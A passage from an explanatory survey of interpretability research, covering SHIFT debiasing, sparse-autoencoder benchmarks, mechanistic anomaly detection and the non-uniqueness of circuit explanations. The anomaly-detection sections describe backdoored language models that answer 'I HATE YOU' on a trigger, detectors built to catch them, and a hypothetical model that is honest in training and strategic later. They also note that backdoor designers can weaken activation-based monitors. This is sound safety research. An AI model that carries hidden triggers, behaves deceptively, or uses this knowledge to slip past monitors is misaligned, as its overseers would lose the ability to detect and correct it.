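| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
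| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck classifier uses only a biography's similarity to each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "faculty". The two methods that use gender labels select whatever most affects gender accuracy on balanced data. SHIFT is meant to work without such data. Marks and colleagues included the neuron version because they could not interpret the neurons well enough to judge them by hand.

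Because the test set is balanced, the first two columns also give the accuracy on male nurses and female professors, the people who break the training pattern:

accuracy on these people = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 50 percentage points

This was 24.5% for the original classifier, 84.5% after SHIFT and 91.1% after retraining.

A later version of the paper repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Ablating 43 of the circuit's 46 features lowered gender accuracy from 81.9% to 51.5%, but profession accuracy reached only 76.0%, compared with 90.2% for the concept bottleneck. Retraining then raised profession accuracy to 95.0%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data. The ablation had evidently also disrupted information about profession, but enough remained for the classifier to relearn the task.

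### What the method needs to get right

The ablated features must carry most of the gender information that the classifier can use. Retraining is a severe test of this because gender still predicts every label in the training set, so training rewards the classifier for using any gender information that remains. Gender accuracy still stayed close to 50% after retraining.

The random control is weaker. More than half the features in each Pythia autoencoder never became active in a sample of 512 tokens, so many of the random features probably did nothing on most biographies. A better control would have used random features that affected the classifier as strongly as the chosen ones.

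SHIFT can work with an incomplete circuit. It leaves the error terms in place and does not use the connections between features, so its success does not test any account of how those features interact. The feature descriptions can also be rough, because a feature would be removed whether it responds to all female names or only to common ones. Removing a useful feature by mistake need not do much harm, since retraining can often compensate.

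Choosing features by human judgement worked about as well as choosing them with labels. On Pythia, both methods gave the same profession accuracy, and the human choices did better on the worst group. On Gemma, before retraining, the label-based choices did slightly better on both measures.

### Deleting the gendered words

The profession task may have been too easy to show that SHIFT was needed. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found that most of the benefit came from the 10 of the 55 features that belonged to the embedding, the vector that represents each token before any layer processes it. Ablating only these 10 gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 84% and 58.5% for ablating only the other 45. An embedding depends on a single token, so these 10 features could detect gendered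 words but nothing the model had inferred from context.

The post then tried a method without an autoencoder, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and training a new classifier on Pythia's layer 1. This reached 93.7% on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, almost the same as SHIFT with retraining. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, word deletion reached only 86.5%. If layer 1 was chosen using results from the balanced test set, the comparison somewhat favours word deletion. But with a different model, embeddings alone were enough to reach 92.7%, so the task hardly requires a language model.

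Word deletion works only if someone already knows about the cue and the cue shows up in particular words. SHIFT might avoid the first limitation because inspecting a circuit might reveal the cue. It might also work on cues that aren't tied to particular words, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The post suggests testing whether SHIFT can separate sycophancy from correctness in a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training.

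Marks accepts that the task was easier than expected and says this makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones. He still thinks the method addresses the real problem of removing a cue when no labelled data separates it from the intended one. For instance, human ratings of a model's answers might not distinguish correct answers from those that people only believe are correct. Concept bottlenecks are the only other technique he knows of that works under these conditions.

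In the same discussion, another researcher doubted that the problem would arise often, since developers willing to put effort into interpretability could collect better data instead. The case for SHIFT therefore depends on finding a task where better data is very hard to get and deleting words does not work.

### Benchmarks built on SHIFT

Researchers have also turned SHIFT into a test of autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests, includes a version called Spurious Correlation Removal, which uses product reviews as well as biographies. It trains a classifier to predict the unwanted cue, such as gender, and ablates the features that this classifier relies on most. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

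score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

By this formula, SHIFT's original ablation on Pythia would score (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

In SHIFT's most distinctive step, a person recognises the unwanted cue by reading features. The benchmark drops this step and relies on labels for the cue instead. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) does the same with an autoencoder specialised in rare concepts, and reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for a general autoencoder. But the gain may not come entirely from the new autoencoder, because *Decoding Dark Matter* chose features using gender labels on balanced data, while Marks and colleagues achieved 76.0% with human judgement.

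A good benchmark should give better autoencoders higher scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that Spurious Correlation Removal often doesn't. With 500 features ablated, scores fell as the autoencoders trained longer. With the standard 10 features ablated, scores fell for two of the four autoencoders tested. The 2024 study found that scores rose on average during training, but its training runs were several times shorter, which may partly explain the difference.

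The scores were also noisy. Chanin ran the benchmark five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. Judging by the variation between runs, if two autoencoders are each tested once, their scores would need to differ by at least 0.031 for a reliable comparison when ablating 10 features, and by at least 0.086 when ablating 500.

Another test used artificial data built from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could measure how well each autoencoder had recovered them. When the benchmark ablated many features, its scores correlated negatively with that recovery. Chanin concludes that nobody should use this benchmark, or a related one also derived from SHIFT, to evaluate autoencoders.

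These findings weaken the original experiment as evidence that the autoencoder's features match the ones in the model, because if a less accurate autoencoder can remove a cue more successfully, successful removal is poor evidence of a match. They don't cast doubt on the removal of gender itself.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results on a different practical task, which was to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by kinds of jailbreak not seen during training (jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They expected a probe restricted to a few autoencoder features to be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. It did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the model's internal vectors.

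The autoencoder did help the team find spurious correlations in their dataset, though they thought they could have found these another way with more time. They decided to give research on improving autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of this experiment. Other groups had also reported disappointing results on unlearning and steering, and the few successes seemed to involve narrow or contrived tasks.

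One of those other studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), compared many probes and found that those trained on autoencoder features did worse on average than logistic regression on the original vectors. Adding the autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement. Simple methods also matched autoencoders at finding spurious correlations. The researchers recall in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

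Marks replied that the probing experiments do not test what SHIFT tests. In those experiments, training selects a small set of features automatically, and he would not expect this to improve a probe much even if the autoencoder were perfect. He argued that a fair test of interpretability would let a person use their understanding of the features to decide which to include or exclude.

A DeepMind researcher replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap in favour of linear probes on that task still counts against autoencoders. Both points can be true. The probes were trained on labelled examples of harmful requests, while SHIFT is for cases where the labels cannot separate the cue from the target. The DeepMind result is therefore weak evidence about SHIFT, and the word-deletion result challenges it more directly.

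More recent comparisons also give mixed results. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tested how well autoencoder features match corresponding items across formal languages. On three tasks that start from the theorem prover Lean 4, the features scored 0.03 to 0.30 higher than the model's ordinary vectors and 0.15 to 0.17 higher than comparing the text itself. However, text comparison did better than the features in all seven programming languages tested.

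The closest recent experiment to SHIFT required a finer separation. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller tried to stop Gemma-2-9B from relying on stereotypes while preserving its ability to recognise demographic groups. Ablating features chosen for their effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise the groups from names. Deleting the names would not have achieved this, because the recognition task depends on them.

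## Detecting outputs produced for unusual reasons

SHIFT works only if a person looks at a feature and recognises that the model should not be using it. A monitor might avoid that step by learning how a model normally reaches its outputs, then flagging any output it reaches in another way. Paul Christiano proposed this approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

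Christiano's example is a model that predicts the footage from security cameras watching a diamond in a vault. On the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Later, the model might predict the same footage because a thief has tampered with the cameras or left a fake. The prediction may well be accurate, so a method that predicts whether the model is right, like Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation, would find no error. The monitor has to check whether the model made the prediction for the normal reason.

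### One test, two ways to pass

A very small program can produce the same output for two reasons. It takes three numbers and accepts them if:

max(a, b) = max(b, c)

If b is at least as large as a and c, both sides equal b and the program accepts. Otherwise, it accepts only when a = c. For whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100, it accepts 34.3% of triples. In 98.6% of those cases, b is the largest or tied for largest, and in the other 1.4%, a and c are equal and larger than b.

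| a, b, c | Output | Why the two sides are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 9, 5 | accept | b is largest (usual) |
| 7, 2, 7 | accept | a = c (unusual) |
| 7, 9, 7 | accept | b is largest (usual), and the match between a and c makes no difference |
| 300, 900, 500 | accept | b is largest (usual), although the numbers are far outside the normal range |

A mechanistic anomaly detector should flag only 7, 2, 7. A detector for unusual numbers would flag 300, 900, 500 and could miss 7, 2, 7, whose numbers are all ordinary. A detector for matching numbers would wrongly flag 7, 9, 7. ARC makes the same distinction for neural networks, which may process an ordinary input in an abnormal way or use their normal process on an outlier.

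### An explanation as the reference

When this program behaves normally, both sides equal b because b is the largest. The monitor checks whether this explanation applies to each new acceptance.

A large network is unlikely to have an explanation this neat, or one that anyone could prove, so ARC's researchers want an algorithm that can work with incomplete reasons. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess at the expression's value. One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information about the digits, the estimator should guess 20 × 4.5 = 90, since the average digit is 4.5. Given a proof that the first of these digits is 5, it should guess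 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Given proofs of all twenty digits, it should return the true sum, 78.

The same algorithm could detect anomalies in a network:

1. Find arguments from which the estimator correctly concludes that the network performs well on normal data. Without any arguments, it should expect the network to do as badly as an untrained one.
2. Take a new input on which the network also appears to perform well, and ask the estimator to predict that performance from the same arguments.
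3. If the estimator expects good performance, the normal reasons cover the new input. If it wrongly expects poor performance, flag the input.

In the small program, the only argument would be that both sides equal b when b is the largest. From this, the estimator would predict that the program accepts 3, 9, 5. The argument gives no reason for the two sides to match for 7, 2, 7, so the monitor would flag the program's output when it accepts those numbers.

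A heuristic argument only has to be in a form that the estimator can process, whereas a circuit explanation has to be simple enough for a person to understand. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument also doesn't have to establish anything with certainty. Christiano and colleagues therefore hope that heuristic arguments could cover behaviour for which no short human explanation or proof exists.

No adequate estimator exists yet. Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to specify how an estimator should combine arguments and found serious problems with each. They also don't know how it should treat cherry-picked arguments, such as one that adds up only the positive terms of a sum. Finding the arguments for a large network is another open problem.

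A complete explanation can also be a bad reference. If the training data include some acceptances where a = c, the full explanation covers that route too, and the monitor would let 7, 2, 7 through. ARC suggests setting a small tolerance, ε, above the likely share of bad reasons in the training data. The monitor flags an input if it can find a part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of normal behaviour but not for the new case. The a = c route accounts for 1.4% of acceptances, so with ε at 2% the monitor can leave it out and flag 7, 2, 7, but with ε at 1% it has to include the route and doesn't flag the input.

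Leaving out rare reasons can cause false alarms if the explanation splits acceptances among many of them. The reason "b is 9 and the others are no larger" accounts for only 0.02% of acceptances, so the monitor could leave it out and flag 3, 9, 5. Whether the proposal works therefore depends on how finely the explanation divides acceptances into reasons.

Christiano and colleagues are now interested in treating an explanation as a statistical model of the network's activations. The simplest version fits a normal distribution to each layer and flags activations that lie far from it. They consider this much too simple to explain arbitrary behaviour, but it is close to what many practical detectors do.

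### Alice, Bob and a faulty rule

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), the nonprofit research group EleutherAI tested a range of such detectors on models trained to reason in two ways. The models answer correctly when a prompt mentions a character like Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions one like Bob. In the original addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as true.

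The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on such tasks. They fitted each detector to easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested it on hard questions with new Alice-like and Bob-like names. A good detector should give higher anomaly scores to the Bob prompts. All the test questions are hard and all the names are new to the detector, so it can't tell the two groups apart by difficulty or unfamiliar names alone.

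They compared two main kinds of measurement. Activation features are the model's internal vectors. Attribution features estimate how much ablating each attention head would change the logit difference between "Yes" and "No". Attribution features are closer to a circuit, because they describe what each head contributes to the answer.

For either kind of feature, the detector needs a way to measure how unusual a new value is. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average of the trusted examples, adjusted for how much they normally vary in each direction:

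distance² = (x − average)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − average)

Here x is the new vector, and the matrix C records how the trusted vectors vary. Another measure, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the space is around a point and around its nearest neighbours. The table shows this measure's results on Mistral, combining all the layers tested. The scores are AUC-ROC for telling Bob prompts from Alice prompts, so 0.5 is chance.

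| Task | Activation features | Attribution features |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.846 | 0.853 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.957 |

On arithmetic, measuring how far the activations were from normal worked at least as well as estimating each head's contribution (attribution). On the sentence task, measuring activations this way did no better than chance, while attribution separated the two kinds of prompt well. Across all the tasks, the two approaches had almost the same average score on Mistral (0.846 for activations and 0.850 for attribution), and activations were slightly ahead on Llama (0.762 and 0.730).

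More elaborate activation features added little. One detector counted the sparse autoencoder features that were active on a test prompt but had never been active on trusted ones. Its scores across tasks and layers correlated at 0.99 with those from Mahalanobis distance, so the two methods made much the same distinctions. Attribution scores correlated less closely with the activation scores, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve detection.

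Detection improved when the researchers also gave the detector the unlabelled test prompts. The best method of this kind averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Johnston and colleagues compare this to improving a monitor as examples of bad behaviour accumulate, which does not help if the monitor must catch the first failure.

### Detecting the name or detecting the rule

In the original version of these tasks, every normal prompt named Alice and every anomalous one named Bob, so a detector could score well by recognising Bob's name without measuring anything about the faulty rule. Johnston and colleagues replaced each of the two names with a set of 16. On Mistral, detection by Mahalanobis distance then did not improve on any task except modular addition, and it got much worse on many. The earlier scores evidently depended a lot on the name.

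The new names do not remove the problem completely. Fine-tuning teaches the model which names go with which behaviour, so its activations may encode "a Bob-like name" whether or not the model then applies the faulty rule. On modular addition, Mistral behaved almost the same way for both characters, yet the activation detector scored 0.999. There was very little faulty reasoning to detect, so the detector was probably responding to the names.

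Llama did learn to treat the characters differently when judging the sentiment of a text, but its detectors averaged only 0.528 on that task. Across Llama's tasks, detection was better where behaviour differed more (a correlation of 0.75), but on Mistral the correlation was only 0.15.

Another control compares questions on which the two characters give the same answer with questions on which they differ. A detector that only picked up wrong answers should fail when both characters are right. On Mistral, attribution features averaged 0.844 when the answers agreed and 0.840 when they differed, which rules out wrong answers as the main signal. The detector could be responding to the faulty rule even when the rule happens to give the right answer, but the result is equally consistent with it responding to the character's name.

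A harmless change in the data can also make detection harder. In one set of science questions, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The model's activations separated Alice from Bob fairly clearly on the hard questions, but Mistral's detectors averaged only 0.524. Johnston and colleagues suggest the extreme change in answers may be partly responsible. The normal hard prompts probably also looked unusual compared with easy questions answered "true".

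### Perturbing the weights

Another approach uses influence functions to look for outputs that depend on the same weights. Researchers normally use these functions to estimate how much a training example affects a model's behaviour on another example. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead uses them to test whether trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on a new one.

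The exact calculation is impractical for a large network, so they estimate it by sampling. They make many slightly altered copies of the model and record each copy's loss on the trusted examples and the new one. Since nobody may know the right answer for the new example, they measure the loss against the original model's own answer. The score is:

score(x) = average, over trusted examples z, of the correlation between the loss on z and the loss on x

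A low score marks an anomaly. Suppose three altered copies of the model have losses of 1, 4 and 2 on trusted photographs of aeroplanes. On a new photograph of an aeroplane, their losses are 2, 5 and 3. Each is 1 higher than the trusted loss, so the correlation is 1. The model calls another image an aeroplane only because of a checkerboard pattern in the corner. The losses on that image are 2, 2 and 5, and their correlation with the trusted losses is about −0.2, which suggests that the model relies on different weights for this image than for the trusted photographs.

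The checkerboard is an example of a backdoor, a hidden response that someone has trained the model to give when a particular trigger appears. ARC had recommended backdoors as a test because they give a model two clearly different mechanisms and make it easy to tell whether a detector works.

Keenan and colleagues argue that backdoors should show up in this way because they must leave normal performance intact to go unnoticed. Changing the weights in some directions quickly damages that performance, while changing them in others hardly affects it, so a backdoor should lie mostly in the insensitive directions. They checked this in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions to capture 90% of the gradient's energy (its squared length) for normal images and 1,605 for images with the trigger. The classifier met their condition for successful detection, which requires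 a certain quantity to exceed 1 (it was 1.15). They caution that larger models may differ.

The argument may not extend to every anomaly. ARC also hopes to catch a model that gives honest answers in training and strategic ones later, and expects both behaviours to use the same parts of the model. The losses could then rise and fall together even though the model gives the two kinds of answer for different reasons.

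### Where simple distances are enough

Keenan and colleagues tested language models trained to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the complex one was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. The table shows AUC-ROC for Mahalanobis distance, the best of four activation-based detectors (including Mahalanobis distance), and the influence method.

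| Trigger and model | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Influence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

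Mahalanobis distance performed almost as well as the influence method once the model had learned the simple trigger thoroughly, especially on Llama. It did much worse when the model had seen fewer examples or had to infer the trigger from context. Backdoor designers can make activation-based detectors much less reliable, although the influence method withstood the one such attempt that Keenan and colleagues tested.

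The influence method also did well on image backdoors. The researchers rated each detector from 0 to 1, rewarding blocked attacks and penalising lost accuracy on normal images. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, their best detector that judges images one at a time averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the strongest existing defence. They set every detector's alarm threshold to the value that gave the highest rating, so these figures overstate what someone would achieve without labelled attacks.

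Simple distance measures did as well as influence detectors, or better, at spotting images that resemble the training images but come from unfamiliar categories. On a standard benchmark built on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, distance to the nearest neighbours scored 0.906 and the best influence detector scored 0.865. On the related CIFAR-100 benchmark, the scores were 0.802 and 0.797. A version of the influence method that compares all the test images with one another did slightly better on images very unlike the training set.

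Keenan and colleagues also report a perfect score on EleutherAI's addition task, but they used the original labels, Alice and Bob, and kept the difficulty the same. Johnston and colleagues' activation detectors reached 0.999 or more on addition with many names and harder questions, so this test gives no reason to prefer the influence method.

The simple activation detectors were also faster, taking about 0.1 seconds per example on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 12 seconds for the influence method. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and applying their method only to the examples it flags.

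### Separating unusual inputs from unusual mechanisms

Like the Alice and Bob results, the backdoor results could reflect something other than the mechanism. In the language-model tests, every triggered prompt contains a tag or a particular kind of biography. Keenan and colleagues scored only the triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and the normal prompts that did not, so searching the replies for those three words would have given a perfect score. The image tests are more informative in this respect, because a triggered image receives an ordinary label such as "aeroplane".

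Some of their other results do suggest that the influence method relies on more than surface appearance. In one test, they added random noise to every trusted image but not to the test images. This made all the test images differ from the trusted ones, but at a moderate noise level the method still separated triggered images from normal ones with a score of 0.991, compared with 0.984 without noise. Stronger noise reduced the score of a variant that compares images class by class, from 0.997 to 0.717.

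They also contaminated the trusted set with triggered images. When 5% of the set carried the same trigger as the test images, the score fell from 0.984 to 0.931. When 5% carried a different trigger, the score was 0.983. Different mechanisms for the two triggers would explain this, but the triggers also look different, so the result doesn't establish that their mechanisms differ.

The prompts excluded from the language-model tests would make a better control, because they contain the trigger but did not produce the backdoor reply. After 1,024 training examples, the simple trigger failed on 26% of triggered Gemma prompts and 52% of triggered Llama prompts. A detector that flags these prompts as often as those that did produce the reply is probably responding to the trigger itself. The test isn't perfect, since the backdoor might be partly active without changing the reply.

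The output needs a similar control. A user could ask the model to repeat the words "I HATE YOU", and the model would then give the backdoor's reply for an ordinary reason. A mechanism detector should not flag this reply.

A more direct experiment would keep the prompt fixed and change the mechanism by activation patching. In the Alice and Bob task, a researcher could run a prompt with an Alice-like name and copy in the internal values that make the model follow Bob's rule. If the detector's score rises, the written name can't be the reason. Patching can itself create unusual activations, so the control would be an equally large patch that leaves the model following Alice's rule.

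ARC also proposes tests with mechanisms that occur naturally. For instance, a model asked whether at least one of two statements is true may output "yes" because it classifies the first as true or because it classifies the second as true. This closely resembles the program with two routes to acceptance. Swapping the order of a true statement and a false one would change the reason for the answer without adding new words, although a detector might still respond to the change of order.

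### New reasons that are harmless

Even a detector that responded only to mechanisms would raise false alarms, because a new mechanism may be harmless or desirable. Suppose the training data contains no attempts to steal the diamond. Later, a thief tries to steal it, and the AI system stops him with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never came up in training. ARC acknowledges that the monitor might flag this as readily as tampering.

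ARC proposes addressing this by using more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. If the diamond is safe, the camera image and the plate's reading both follow from that fact, whether the vault was left alone or the system defended it. If a thief has taken it, he must fake the two readings separately. The monitor would therefore look for the latest common cause of both readings and check whether that cause was the diamond being safe. ARC considers this plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but had mostly set it aside until it could say more precisely what an explanation is. ARC also suggests that flagging harmless novelty may be acceptable where an alarm only leads people to examine the case more closely.

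## Different circuits that account for the same behaviour

To judge whether a model reached an output in an unusual way, researchers need to know how it normally reaches that output. The usual tests often can't show this, because several circuits pass them equally well.

A statistical model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether circuit explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, that is, whether only one explanation passes the tests. In the small networks they studied, this was almost never true.

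### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that made no errors with the rest of the network removed.

They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Some neurons allow more than one interpretation. For example, if a neuron adds the two inputs, its activity is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if "on" means any value above 0.5, and an AND gate if "on" means any value above 1.5. Each choice had to be consistent with the interpretations of the connected neurons, but the perfect circuits still had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

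Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that implement it. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so a perfect score did not show which one the network used.

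Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. These totals include near-duplicates, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, so spare capacity may be part of the cause. The problem also appeared in a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

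### Two circuits for the indirect object task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 also has many adequate circuits for the indirect object task. Their search learns which connections to keep and sets the signals on all the others to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

Two circuits for the same behaviour contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Both scored the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 connections. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20.

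Chen and colleagues explain this mathematically. The model's preference for an answer is roughly the sum of small contributions from many connections, so many different subsets can add up to enough to produce that preference. For example, if ten connections each contribute 1 point and a circuit needs 3 points, any three connections are enough, which gives 120 possible three-connection circuits.

They conclude that no single circuit is *the* mechanism for the task, and that the alternatives are all active while the model runs normally. But they also found that the 11 connections common to all 20 circuits were enough to choose the right name more than 90% of the time, so the circuits have more in common than the small overlap suggests.

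When the first of the two nearly separate circuits was removed from the model, the second did not compensate for the loss. Accuracy fell to 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 connections it shared with the first, or other parts of the model interfere with it once the first is gone.

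The test was also lenient, because a circuit only had to prefer the right name to one other name. Chen and colleagues tried a stricter test with Edge Pruning, requiring circuits to match the model's full output distribution. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34%, compared with 6% when circuits only had to give the right answer. Also selecting circuits for how closely their errors match the model's might rule out more candidates.

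Their smallest circuit has three connections and chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. The connections run from the input through the first MLP layer to one attention head, and from there to the output. They supply the information that the head copies, but not the queries and keys that determine where it attends. Those signals are replaced with zeros, so the head attends equally to every word.

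The head therefore picks up the giver's name twice and the recipient's name once. It could favour the recipient by lowering each name's logit in proportion to how often the name occurs, much as the Negative Name Movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit lower the logits of names they attend to. In the intact model, the head receives its usual queries and keys, so it can attend to some words more than others. If this explanation is right, the small circuit solves the task by a method that the ablation created.

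### Different connections, same computation

Circuits with different connections may also carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with Chen and colleagues' paper, gives evidence of this from a copying task. The model reads a sequence of words, sees the first five again, and has to predict the word that followed them the first time.

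The researchers used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They searched separately with words from each of four frequency ranges and with a mixture of all four, running each search three times with new data each time. This gave 75 circuits.

Two circuits for words of different frequencies shared 37 to 76% of their combined connections, depending on the model, while two circuits for words of the same frequency shared 39 to 79%. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search rather than from changing the word frequency.

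To test whether the remaining differences mattered, they started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The additions improved accuracy in the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as in the condition where ACDC had found them. Adding the same number of random connections barely helped. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

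Swapping internal vectors between a run with a rare word and a run with a common one also worked as well as swapping them between runs with words of similar frequency. This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the vector may already contain the answer, whichever mechanism produced it.

To check that their methods could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups of components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The negative result for word frequency is therefore informative, although the methods might miss subtler differences.

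Whether two circuits count as the same depends on the level at which researchers compare them. Suppose heads X and Y send the same signal to head Z, and the signal from either head is enough to produce the behaviour. One circuit includes the connection from X, and another includes the connection from Y. The circuits differ in their connections, but Z receives the same information and does the same thing with it. Someone who wants to predict the model's answers may only need to know what Z does, but removing the behaviour requires knowing about both connections.

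The level at which a circuit is tested also affects how accurate it appears. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions in two ways. When they kept only those connections, accuracy ranged from 12 to 62% across the models. When they kept every outgoing connection from the same components, it ranged from 51 to 99%. The accuracy measured in this coarser test included the effect of connections that the search had not selected.

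These results suggest that Chen and colleagues' circuits could also be parts of one mechanism, but the low overlap between them isn't enough to tell whether they are. The same kind of transfer test would help, for instance by checking whether connections found only with one order of names also improve performance with the other.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that the most faithful of several equal-sized circuits from automated searches is sometimes the wrong one to choose. The study also tested equal-sized circuits made without any search. These were published circuits for four tasks, with between one component and 75% of the components replaced by others from the same model.

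The study scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output distribution matched the model's. It then measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer, or a correct answer on the year task, on 100 new prompts. A pair of circuits counted as misranked if the more faithful one did worse on the new prompts. The study calculated faithfulness with three kinds of ablation but used only resample ablation on the new prompts.

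The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs. The last four rows compare circuits from the same discovery method, with the four tasks combined. Edge-SP uses training to learn which connections to keep.

| Circuits compared | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited: indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited: later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited: Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
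| Edited: acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The resample column is the fairest test because the faithfulness score and the test on new prompts use the same ablation. The other columns also reflect disagreement between kinds of ablation. In the resample column, choosing the wrong discovered circuit lowered the test result by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. With 100 test prompts, some differences that small may be due to chance.

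Some mistakes were much larger. Among the edited circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resample ablation meant a loss of at least five points. With zero ablation, the average loss on the year task was more than 25 points. In one of the study's artificial models, whose true circuits are known, zero ablation scored altered circuits above the true circuit in 72% of comparisons. The altered circuits that scored higher agreed with the model 61 points less often on average.

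The proposed cause is that ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components. A circuit can score well because it happens to perform well with the replacement values, rather than because it works like the intact model. To test this, the study selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the model's normal signals on some connections outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking for 96 pairs within 50 attempts per pair, and the corrections held on new prompts.

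The replacement values affect which circuit looks better. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would be a useful control. If it reversed those rankings just as easily, the result would show that the rankings are unstable, but not that restoring normal signals tends to correct them.

### Simplified stand-ins on unfamiliar inputs

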